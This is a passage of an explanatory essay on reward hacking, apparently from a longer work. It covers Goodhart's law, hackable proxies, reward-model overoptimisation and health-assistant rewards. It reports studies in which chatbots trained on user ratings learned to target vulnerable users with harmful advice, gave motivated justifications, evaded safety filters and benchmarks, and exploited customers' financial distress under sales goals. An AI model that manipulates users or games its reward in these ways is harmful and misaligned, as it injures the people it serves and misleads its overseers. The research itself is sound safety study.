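In one version, the notes on gameable and non-gameable users differed only in the user's favourite colour. For example, a gameable user might have a red stethoscope cover and a non-gameable one a blue stress ball. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster from colours than from the "gullible" label, perhaps because the label had made it more careful. In another version there were no notes, and the users' opening messages revealed little about which group they were in. The model struggled to tell the two groups apart in one exchange but did so easily with two.

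The last version gave both groups identical openings, so the model could identify a user only from how the conversation went. Its behaviour was harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. Harmful behaviour towards the other users would matter more if gameable users were rare. If gameable users were 2% of the population and the rates stayed the same, about 93% of the harmful conversations would be with other users, whose low ratings would push the model to target users more selectively or to stop the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues expect the rates to depend on the proportion of gameable users.

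These results support the second of the four levels of person model, personal predictions. They also support a shallow version of the fourth level, the overseer model, because the trained system predicts how a user will rate it. The results don't require a psychological model, since a network can learn that encouragement gets high ratings from people who like red without representing anything about why.

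There is weaker evidence that trained systems reason about their users' psychology. The researchers asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before replying. One test case was a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was described in notes about him as overly dependent on the chatbot. The model wrote that it had to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy", and then advised him to take the drug. When the notes listed traits typical of non-gameable users, the model behaved harmlessly.

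That looks like a plan based on the man's beliefs and needs, but written reasoning is poor evidence of what produced a reply. In most cases the model justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the situation. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and draw no firm conclusion about how the model decides.

### Safety training, filters and benchmarks

The researchers tried to prevent the behaviour in two ways, and neither was reliable. One was to mix standard safety examples into each round, but the therapy model remained harmful even when these made up three quarters of the training data.

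Filtering worked somewhat better. Before training, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed the conversations it judged harmful. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The judge's input included the failed tool call, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. But the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to catch. In the therapy setting, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that were left.

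Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. On public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, the trained models often scored about the same as the original, and the model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. This is to be expected, because the behaviour depends on cues about the user that benchmark questions seldom contain. Adding safety examples improved some scores without making the therapy model less harmful, so a developer who relied on the scores would have been falsely reassured.

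### From simulated users to real ones

All the users in these experiments were language models, in situations built to reward bad behaviour. The booking tool always failed, and users who took a harmful action always had a good experience. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that targeting can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to produce much more harm than short conversations did. The experiment therefore doesn't show how agents that learn over months, as Silver and Sutton propose, would behave.

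In three of the four settings, the chatbot started as a copy of the model that rated it, which may have made the task unusually easy. That ease probably isn't the main explanation for the results, because harmful behaviour also emerged in the advice setting, where GPT-4o-mini played the user, and in three sizes of Gemma 2, a different family of models.

A harder problem is that simulated users don't react as people do. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared the two in conversations with chatbots and found that simulated users were highly sycophantic from their first response, while people's sycophancy rose only gently. Simulated users also sought a relationship with the chatbot to a consistently high degree however it responded, while people adjusted to its responses. A chatbot that learns from simulated users may overestimate how warmly people will receive flattery, and it gets little practice at detecting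 when someone has become less friendly towards it.

Newer models need no training on ratings to exploit what users tell them. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models, some released in 2026, act as a company's chat assistant. They recorded which of two options each model recommended without a sales goal, then told it to get the customer to take the other one. In one case, an airline passenger short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the passenger's tight budget as the reason.

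Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do it. The exception among the 15, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies. To measure targeting, Jiang and colleagues compared each disclosure with its opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Across nine open models, a sales goal increased exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for customers who had plenty. For anxious customers, the difference was 6.7 points. The models exploited knowledgeable customers more than those who admitted to knowing little, so they did not target everyone who seemed weak.

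The customers volunteered these facts, so the models did not have to infer them. Turning a tight budget into a reason to accept less money takes some idea of what might persuade a worried person, which is some evidence for the psychological level. But the models answered a fixed message rather than a live customer, and a bad argument about money might not persuade anyone. The results also help explain why exploitative pitches are difficult to filter out. Language models without special training identified them with an average accuracy of at most 62%, while classifiers trained for the task reached 79%.

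*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India that tracked changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers with a hidden objective raised participants' odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated those advisers as helpful. The models were following instructions, but an agent trained on such ratings could learn the same behaviour, because the ratings stay high when the advice gets worse.

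### Reading a user's traits from inside a model

Researchers can also look for information about the user in a model's internal activity. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, using the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat. As the model reads a conversation, each layer produces 5,120 numbers, called activations. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that turn a weighted sum of the activations into a probability, such as the probability that the user is over 64.

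Language models generated the conversations by playing users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. After each conversation, the researchers added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is", or its equivalent for another trait, and probed the activations at that point. On conversations not used to train the probes, the best probes identified the trait correctly 94% to 98% of the time.

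A probe can score highly even if the model has inferred nothing about the user, because the words alone may reveal the answer. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier only on short word sequences from the same conversations, with no access to the model, and it scored 92% to 98%. The role-players had written their lines to reveal the trait. Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal user model.

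Chen and colleagues' steering experiment provides better evidence. They shifted the model's activations in a direction associated with a user trait, using a second set of probes trained for this purpose. The answers changed to match the trait on 93% to 100% of questions, as judged by GPT-4. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first offered both direct and connecting flights. After its activations were shifted toward low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights.

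Information in these directions can clearly change what the model writes. It is less clear that the directions represent a belief about the user, because a direction that means "write for someone poor" would produce the same answers. The probes that read traits most accurately were worse at steering the model than the second set.

The team then gave 19 people a chatbot with a dashboard that displayed its guesses about them. After six exchanges, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. A dashboard that always displayed "adult, college-educated, female" would have averaged at least 82%, because all 19 participants had degrees, at least 17 were in the dashboard's 18-to-64 age band, and 11 were women. The comparison is a little harsh, since the probes were not given the group's makeup, but results from such a uniform group are weak evidence about whether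 the model tells people apart.

Later probes have the same difficulty with cues. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), probes identified users' demographic groups with 100% accuracy about halfway through each model's layers, from introductions that sometimes stated the group outright. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) found that activations produced by planted cues can differ substantially from those that arise in natural conversation, and that probes trained on planted cues transferred poorly to natural conversation. A probe that works on "I am a 70-year-old woman" may therefore miss what a model infers from ordinary messages.

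A successful probe shows that information about a trait is present in a form that a simple classifier can read. A system could use this information to make personal predictions, the second level, but the probe isn't evidence of the third, because a user's age and education are not their beliefs or wants. The probe also can't show that rewards produced the information, because language models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people often adjust what they say to their listeners.

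### Agents that start without human text

Game-playing agents avoid this complication because they can start from random weights. In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and both score whenever either delivers a soup. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a simplified version by self-play, in which an agent practises only with copies of itself. These agents were excellent with their copies but much worse with people. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and would stand waiting for its soup while their human partner filled the other.

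The researchers also recorded about 16 games between people for each kitchen layout and trained a network on half of the games to copy the players' moves. They then trained a new agent with this network as its partner. In a study with 60 people, the new agent scored higher than the self-play agents in three layouts and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

The imitation human was a first-level model. It pooled all the players and predicted a typical next move from the current state of the kitchen, with no memory of who was playing. Even this crude model helped, although the researchers had to supply it. But relying on it caused a planning agent to get stuck in loops when its partner was a second imitation, trained on the other half of the games.

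The benefit may have come from more varied practice rather than from the human data. The imitation moved more erratically than a self-play agent, so practising with it exposed the new agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues raised this possibility and thought it unlikely, but later work makes it look more plausible. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) paired self-play agents that had trained separately. In the hardest layout, they averaged 163 points with their own copies and only 59 with each other. When practice games started from situations that arise between separately trained agents, the score between such agents rose to 140, although each agent still practised only with copies of itself. Much of what had looked like a failure to understand a partner was unfamiliarity with the positions that the partner created, though these partners were other agents, not people.

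Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, had already shown that training with varied partners could replace human data. They trained 32 self-play agents and saved copies of each when it was untrained, half-skilled and expert. They then trained a new agent with all of these copies as partners. In a study with 114 people, the new agent delivered more soups with human partners than self-play agents did, and more than an agent trained with a model that imitated humans. Participants also preferred it. When the less skilled copies were left out of training, average deliveries with a human-imitating model fell from 10.6 to 4.7.

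That is good evidence that an agent can work well with people without data about them. It is weaker evidence against human models in general, because the imitation model of a human in this comparison had learned from only a few games per layout. The scores also don't show whether the new agent recognised what kind of partner it had or learned habits that suit almost anyone. They support a first-level model of partners and are compatible with a second-level one.

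The practice partners differed in skill, however, but they were all trying to maximise the same score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained this way that met a partner who preferred to cook tomato soup. The agent ignored the partner's moves and added onions, which made the soup worthless. A game's designers can fix the score in advance, but a health assistant whose reward depends on its user's satisfaction would have to notice what that user prefers.

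In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) looked for a model of the partner inside the agent. Their agents were model-free, had a memory and earned reward only for soup. Each artificial partner had its own speed at preparing ingredients and at serving, and the agent could tell the partner which job to do. Probes could recover both speeds from the agent's memory, increasingly well as a game went on, even for partners the agent had never played with. The agents learned this second-level model without an explicit objective to do so and without any human text.

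Probes did markedly worse on agents that met the same range of partners but couldn't assign jobs. This comparison is more informative than a high probe score alone, because partners' speeds varied for both kinds of agent. Assigning jobs may also have let an agent see more of what its partner could do. Either way, agents that could direct a partner encoded more information about it. A health assistant that gives advice is in a similar position. People are much harder to model than cooks with two fixed speeds, but modeling them brings the same kind of reward.

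## Why does a useful measure stop tracking its goal when an agent maximises it?

In everyday use, a thumbs-up is reasonable evidence that an answer was helpful, but it became poor evidence once Williams and colleagues trained chatbots to get thumbs-ups.

The economist Charles Goodhart described this pattern in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as saying that a statistical relationship "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The psychologist Donald Campbell made a related observation about social statistics in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). Campbell's law, as it is now known, holds that the more people base decisions on a number, the more others will try to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended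 to monitor". Campbell's law therefore also covers damage to the thing being measured. For example, if a step count becomes a target, it may stop tracking fitness, and the user may also stop enjoying walks.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Neither law explains why the relationship breaks. Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms, which can occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose an assistant tries many headache remedies and keeps the one with the best pain reports. Each report reflects the real relief plus an error, perhaps because the user was in a good mood. The winning remedy probably works well, but it was probably also lucky. If relief $G$ and error $\varepsilon$ are independent and normally distributed, and the error averages zero, then a remedy with score $m$ has expected relief

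$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid m] = \mu + (m-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average. With equal variances, a remedy that scores two points above average is really only one point above average, but it is still the best choice available. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction.

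*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law instead of a normal distribution, and their tail is thicker than the goal's, the highest scores go with lower values of the goal. For example, if a watch occasionally records 40,000 steps because of a fault, an agent that looks for the user's most active days will mostly find faults.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. An extra hour of sleep is usually good for someone who gets six hours, but someone who sleeps 14 hours a day may well be ill. The measure might fail because the designer fitted too simple a rule to ordinary nights, or because the relationship between sleep and health changes beyond some point.

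Causal Goodhart occurs when the agent changes the measure without changing what made it track the goal. Students who often open a language app may also learn more, because motivated students do both. An agent rewarded for visits could increase them by sending notifications, but this would not make the students more motivated or improve their Spanish.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone with different goals. If an assistant recommends the recipes with the most likes, a food company can buy likes for its own recipes. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect", named after a story in which the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

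*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that regressional Goodhart doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. Both objections are fair. Ordinary noise makes the results of optimisation disappointing, a much smaller problem than harmful results. The adversarial category also overlaps with the causal one for a reinforcement learning agent. An assistant that inflates a step count changes the measure directly, and it does so because a designer rewarded it for the measure, as in the cobra story. This is a form of reward hacking: getting high reward in ways that the people who set the reward did not want.

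### A step counter with a loophole

Suppose a health assistant's reward is the number of steps on its user's watch. The assistant has $B$ units of effort. Effort $a$ spent on getting the user to walk adds $1000\sqrt{a}$ real steps a day. Effort $b$ spent on spurious steps, for example by getting the user to swing the arm with the watch on it, adds $200b$ to the count. The tracker shows

$$T = 1000\sqrt{a} + 200b, \qquad a + b = B.$$

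Walking has diminishing returns because the user has limited time and energy. One more unit of effort on walking adds about $500/\sqrt{a}$ steps, which exceeds the 200 from a unit of spurious effort while $a$ is below 6.25. The agent therefore puts all its effort into walking up to $B = 6.25$ and any further effort into spurious steps. The last column of the table includes an assumed harm worth 50 steps for each unit of spurious effort, perhaps from wasting the user's time.

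| Effort $B$ | Steps on the tracker | Real steps | Value after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 6.25 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 25 | 6,250 | 2,500 | about 1,560 |
| 56.25 | 12,500 | 2,500 | 0 |

At $B = 25$, the agent could take 5,000 real steps if it spent all its effort on walking. Instead it takes 2,500, and the tracker shows more than 6,000. A designer who tested this reward with a weak agent would have found nothing wrong, because every recorded step is real up to $B = 6.25$. The reward function is the same in every row, and only the agent's capacity to act on it changes.

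The result depends on spurious steps staying as easy to add as the agent puts more effort into them. If they had diminishing returns too, and added only $200\sqrt{b}$, the agent would spend one twenty-sixth of its effort on them however large $B$ was. At $B = 25$, the user would take about 4,900 real steps. So a loophole can be nearly harmless if its returns diminish as quickly as those from honest ways of earning reward.

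Economists have studied a similar problem with employees. In a 1991 paper, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In the version set out in *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (2024), the worker chooses a list of efforts $a$ to maximise expected pay minus personal cost:

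$$\beta \cdot a - c(a)$$

The contract $\beta$ sets a rate of pay for each task, and the rate is zero for any task the employer cannot measure. If effort on one task makes effort on the others more tiring, a higher rate for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) cites Holmström and Milgrom's example of a teacher whose bonus for test scores encourages test practice at the expense of creative problem-solving, so the school may do better to pay a fixed salary. The paper also applies this lesson to self-driving cars, since it is easy to reward a quick arrival but hard to reward consideration for other drivers.

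In the step example, the watch gives the same reward for a real step and a spurious one, and no reward for health. But the fixed salary has no useful equivalent for the assistant. Many teachers would teach well without a bonus, while a reinforcement learning agent can't learn from a reward that never changes.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's result to AI agents, and describes the structure of the performance metric in AI alignment as uniquely transparent. This transparency could let designers predict which tasks an agent will neglect. The advantage is weaker in Silver and Sutton's proposal, where the reward comes from a neural network that is repeatedly retrained on feedback.

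### When a proxy can be hacked at all

A constant reward does have one attraction, which is that nobody can hack it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigated which other proxies are equally safe. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that it ranks in the opposite order to the true reward:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

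Here $J$ is the expected total reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can choose any policy, including those that act at random, a proxy for a non-constant goal is unhackable only if the proxy is constant or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does.

The proof is short for agents that can remember a choice they made at the start. Suppose a proxy is unhackable and not constant, so that one fitness plan is best by both measures and another is worst by both. Take a third plan that lies 60% of the way from worst to best on the proxy, but 40% of the way on true benefit. The agent could instead flip a coin to choose between the best and worst plans, which on average puts it halfway up both scales. The third plan scores higher than the coin flip on the proxy but lower on true benefit, so the proxy is hackable, which contradicts the assumption. To avoid this, every plan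 must have the same position on both scales, so both measures must rank all plans identically.

Ruling out policies with low proxy reward doesn't help, because the theorem also applies to the set of nearly optimal policies. Unhackable proxies that differ from the goal exist when the agent must choose from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. Rewarding it for only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but rewarding it for only the attic is not, because cleaning the attic would then earn more reward than cleaning the other two rooms.

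A hackable proxy might not be hacked. Skalse and colleagues note that a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward also counts against a proxy, though an agent is unlikely to "solve climate change in the course of learning how to wash dishes". Practically every real signal fails their test, so the theorem is little help in choosing between heart rate and step counts.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts from a reference policy under which the proxy correlates with the true reward. The proxy is hackable if maximising it leaves the true reward lower than under the reference policy. This definition is closer to what a user would want to know, but the answer depends on the reference policy. The assistant with $B = 25$ has hacked its reward if it is compared with the weaker assistant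 that delivered 2,500 real steps, but not if it is compared with having no assistant.

### Why the goal can rise before it falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to explain why performance on the goal can rise and then fall as training improves the proxy. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The achievable points form a solid shape with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. If the proxy and the goal point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction improves both at first. Once training reaches a side of the shape, it can only continue along that side in a direction that still raises the proxy, which may lead away from the goal.

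In a simplified case, a user has ten free hours a week, and an assistant is rewarded for the active hours that the user's watch records. An hour at the gym takes two free hours, including travel, while an hour of pottering at home takes one. The watch counts both as active, but only the gym makes the user fitter. If the assistant starts from zero and follows the steepest increase in recorded active hours, the proxy, it adds both kinds of hour equally until the user does 3.3 hours of each and has no free time left. After that, it can gain active hours only by replacing each gym hour with two hours of pottering. Active hours then rise from 6.7 to 10, while gym hours fall from 3.3 to zero.

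Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such reversals are in small artificial environments, including grids and branching trees, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Because the tasks were random, this figure does not estimate how often a heart-rate reward would fail. The problem was less severe for short-sighted agents, which is more relevant here because Silver and Sutton want agents with long horizons.

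Designers can also use the geometry to decide when to stop training. If they can put an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the goal, they can stop once further changes in behaviour bring too little extra proxy reward. Stopping early prevented the fall in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The designers of a health assistant would need an independent assessment of users' health to estimate the angle, and if they underestimated it, the guarantee against a fall would no longer hold.

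### Measured over-optimisation

The best-known measurements of this rise and fall come from language models trained with reward models, networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human comparisons are expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold model's score for its answers.

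They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other, best-of-$n$, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. The gold scores fitted these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

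The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. The best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, halfway to the point where all the improvement has disappeared. Under reinforcement learning, the peak comes about 37% of the way to the equivalent point. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

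Ordinary regressional noise cannot make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the language model moved toward answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Larger proxy models and more data reduced the damage, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

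Gao and colleagues found that a language model five times larger did not over-optimise any more than the smaller one. This seems to count against the idea that more capable agents do more damage to a measure, but they compared only two sizes and considered their GPT-3-era models too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose. They warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models could. Their setup also leaves out any difference between what people choose when comparing answers and what they want.

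*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports curves of the same general shape for methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fits these curves. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much extra data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

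$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the designer allows. The best gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, though for the smallest proxy model $\log M$ fitted about equally well. Taken literally, the square-root form implies that doubling the improvement from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. It also implies that the permitted distance from the original model should grow only with the logarithm of the data. Developers commonly penalise that distance, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments the penalty had the same effect as stopping early.

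Collecting new comparisons during training should help more than continuing with old ones. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting training into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, provided $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stayed the same. They did not test this. The calculation concerns only the proxy's errors in predicting the gold model, so new comparisons would not help if the gold model itself rewarded the wrong thing.

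### What grounding fixes and what it leaves

The reward models in these experiments prejudge answers, scoring them before anyone acts on them. Much of the damage came when the models were used to score unfamiliar kinds of answers. A heart-rate monitor avoids this problem because it can record the results of an exercise plan that no expert has seen. Silver and Sutton are therefore right that grounding removes an important source of error, the rater's ignorance of consequences. The over-optimisation curves are more relevant to the neural network that would combine raw readings such as pulse into a reward, because it too could be used in situations unlike those it was trained on. They don't apply directly to the readings themselves.

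Grounding a reward does not narrow the gap between the measure and the goal. In the step example, the user wanted to be healthier, but the watch measures arm movement, which it does correctly. The reward is fully grounded because the watch records every step after the fact, yet 60% of the recorded steps are spurious at $B = 25$.

The agent can also still influence the measurement, and moving to grounded rewards can make this more dangerous. An expert who reviewed the assistant's plans in advance would notice the advice to swing an arm in front of the television and give it a low score. A reward based only on the step count doesn't depend on how the steps were recorded. Prejudgement limits an agent to plans that look good to the expert, which also blocks some ways of cheating. The agent has more ways to affect a measurement when it depends on a person. It could fake a higher tensile strength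 for a simulated material only by exploiting the simulator, but it could improve a pain report by making the user reluctant to complain.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, develop this concern into a theorem. They consider objectives that evaluate outcomes, rather than actions directly, especially dangerous in very capable agents. Grounded rewards evaluate outcomes. In one of their examples, a coding agent for an electricity grid earns reward for reducing the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

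The theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises a fixed proxy. It gives a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

$$\text{bits required} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\, D$$

Here $p$ is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. $D$ is larger when maximising an unrelated reward would leave people much further below the safety threshold. A proxy must identify more than one safe outcome, because the first may turn out to be unattainable and the agent would then need another.

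How alarming this is depends on the numbers assumed. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, and maximising an unrelated reward yields about 0.01. If $p$ is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, roughly the text of a short novel, which would not be hard to collect. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive requirement for their coding agent because they suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

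They also assume that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, except within groups of similar outcomes. People's preferences are more regular than that. Someone who wants to be able to climb the stairs at 70 will probably want to at 75, under many circumstances. The theorem shows a real danger in maximising a fixed measure of outcomes, but it doesn't prove that a health assistant would need an impossible amount of information.

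Marklund and colleagues also prove that a proxy containing very little information can still be useful if the agent optimises it only weakly, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The weak assistant in the step example, for instance, delivered 2,500 real steps with a reward function that a stronger agent would exploit. To benefit from stronger agents as well, Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep learning people's preferences while it operates. Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward function is one attempt to do this.

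## What happens when health measurements or exam results are the reward?

Researchers have tested a real assistant with a reward similar to that of the imaginary one that padded its user's step count. HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests walks or other activities suited to its user's surroundings, while a fitness tracker counts the user's steps. It is one of the working systems closest to Silver and Sutton's health assistant.

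### Prompts rewarded by steps

In the first HeartSteps trial, the app decided at random, not with a learning agent, whether to send each of 44 adults a suggestion. It did this up to five times a day for six weeks. Suggestions to walk added an average of 59 steps over the next half hour, an increase of 24%. At the start of the trial they added 271 steps, more than doubling the count, but the effect faded over the weeks.

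An agent that learned when to send suggestions, and when to hold back, might slow that decline. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, designed one for a 90-day trial in people with mildly high blood pressure. Five times a day it chooses whether to send a suggestion, and its reward is

$$R_t = \log(\text{steps in the 30 minutes after decision } t)$$

It sends a suggestion with probability

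$$\Pr\big(f(s)^\top \beta > \eta(x)\big)$$

Here $f(s)^\top \beta$ is the predicted gain in reward from a suggestion in situation $s$. The features $f(s)$ are the user's location, how much they use the app, how variable their steps have been at this time of day over the past week, and how many suggestions they have had lately. The algorithm learns the weights $\beta$ separately for each user and updates them every night. The threshold $\eta(x)$ is the estimated loss of future reward from sending another suggestion. It depends only on a "dosage" $x$, which rises by one with each suggestion and shrinks by 5% between decisions, so a suggestion's contribution to the dosage halves in under three days.

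The agent's horizon is short. In simulations built from the first trial, a discount factor of 0.9 per decision worked best, which gives steps taken a week later about 2.5% of the weight of steps taken now. Liao and colleagues explain that a longer horizon makes learning slower and noisier, and users may lose interest before the agent has learned anything. Silver and Sutton's assistant, which plans over months, would face the same problem on a larger scale.

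In a pilot with eight people, seven took more steps after the suggestions began than in a first week without the app. The average increase was 125 steps per half hour, but the pilot had no comparison group, so some of the increase may have come from the app's novelty or other features. One participant became less responsive around 10 July, but the agent did not start sending fewer suggestions until about 16 July. Another never responded much, yet the agent kept sending suggestions with a probability of 20% to 40%.

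Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, analysed a later stage of the trial, with 91 users. The algorithm makes random choices and learns from noisy data, so a pattern in its predictions for a user may be due to chance. To check, they reran it 500 times on simulated copies of the users, with the effect being tested removed. In the real trial, the algorithm almost always predicted that suggestions would help 17 of the 63 users with enough data, more users than in any rerun. For 39 of 60 users, its predictions depended consistently on how variable their recent activity had been at that time of day, again more than in any rerun. App use, which the designers had expected to matter, produced a consistent pattern in only four of 43 users, fewer than chance tended to produce.

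The algorithm therefore seems to have reached the second level of person model, personal predictions, for at least some users. It learned mostly about their routines. The analysis doesn't show that this learning made anyone walk more.

### What a tracker misses

Liao and colleagues note that incidental hand movements make step counts from a wristband noisy. Because the reward uses the logarithm of the step count, this noise has a larger effect when the user is sitting still. Thirty spurious steps on top of ten real ones raise the reward as much as 1,500 real steps on top of 500. If hand movements are equally common with and without a suggestion, they only slow learning. But users may move a hand to pick up the phone and read a suggestion, so a suggestion could raise the reward slightly without any walking. Sleep duration has a similar weakness, since wrist trackers infer sleep largely from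 stillness and pulse and can mistake someone lying quietly awake for someone asleep.

Missing data may be a bigger problem than noise. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* analyzed ten participants from *HeartSteps II*, a year-long trial with overweight adults in Southern California. One requirement for selection was that less than 40% of a participant's main measurements were missing. People may take their trackers off because the app irritates them, among many other reasons. The HeartSteps algorithm skips decisions for which it has no step count, so it receives no penalty when a user gives up on the tracker, the outcome its designers most wanted to avoid.

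The half-hour window leaves out even more. Its data don't show whether a walk was extra or one the user would have taken that evening anyway, and they don't include blood pressure, the reason for the trial.

Lin, Miao and colleagues (2026) aim at health more directly in *Precision Physical Activity Prescription via Reinforcement Learning for Functional Actions*. Their method treats the pattern of someone's daily steps over a period as the action, and searches for the pattern associated with the lowest risk to that person's heart and metabolism. It learns from the US research programme All of Us, which has months of step counts and repeated health measurements. Health risk is a better target than step counts, but illness makes people walk less, so a method that learns from past records can treat an effect of good health as a cause of it.

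Changes in resting heart rate, which Silver and Sutton suggest as part of a fitness reward, are hard to attribute even in a planned trial. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity* is the protocol for a trial in patients with dangerous deposits in their coronary arteries. The app randomises each message, so the researchers can compare steps in the next three hours with and without one. For long-term changes, including resting heart rate, they have no control group and can only compare one phase of the trial with the other. A fall in a patient's heart rate could be due to the messages or to a new drug. A learning agent would also have to work out which of several hundred messages caused the change.

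### Insulin doses in a simulator

An insulin pump has far more control over a person's body than an app that sends suggestions. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) let an agent operate a pump in a simulation of a patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, the agent saw the past four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chose the next dose. Its reward was a medical index of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar.

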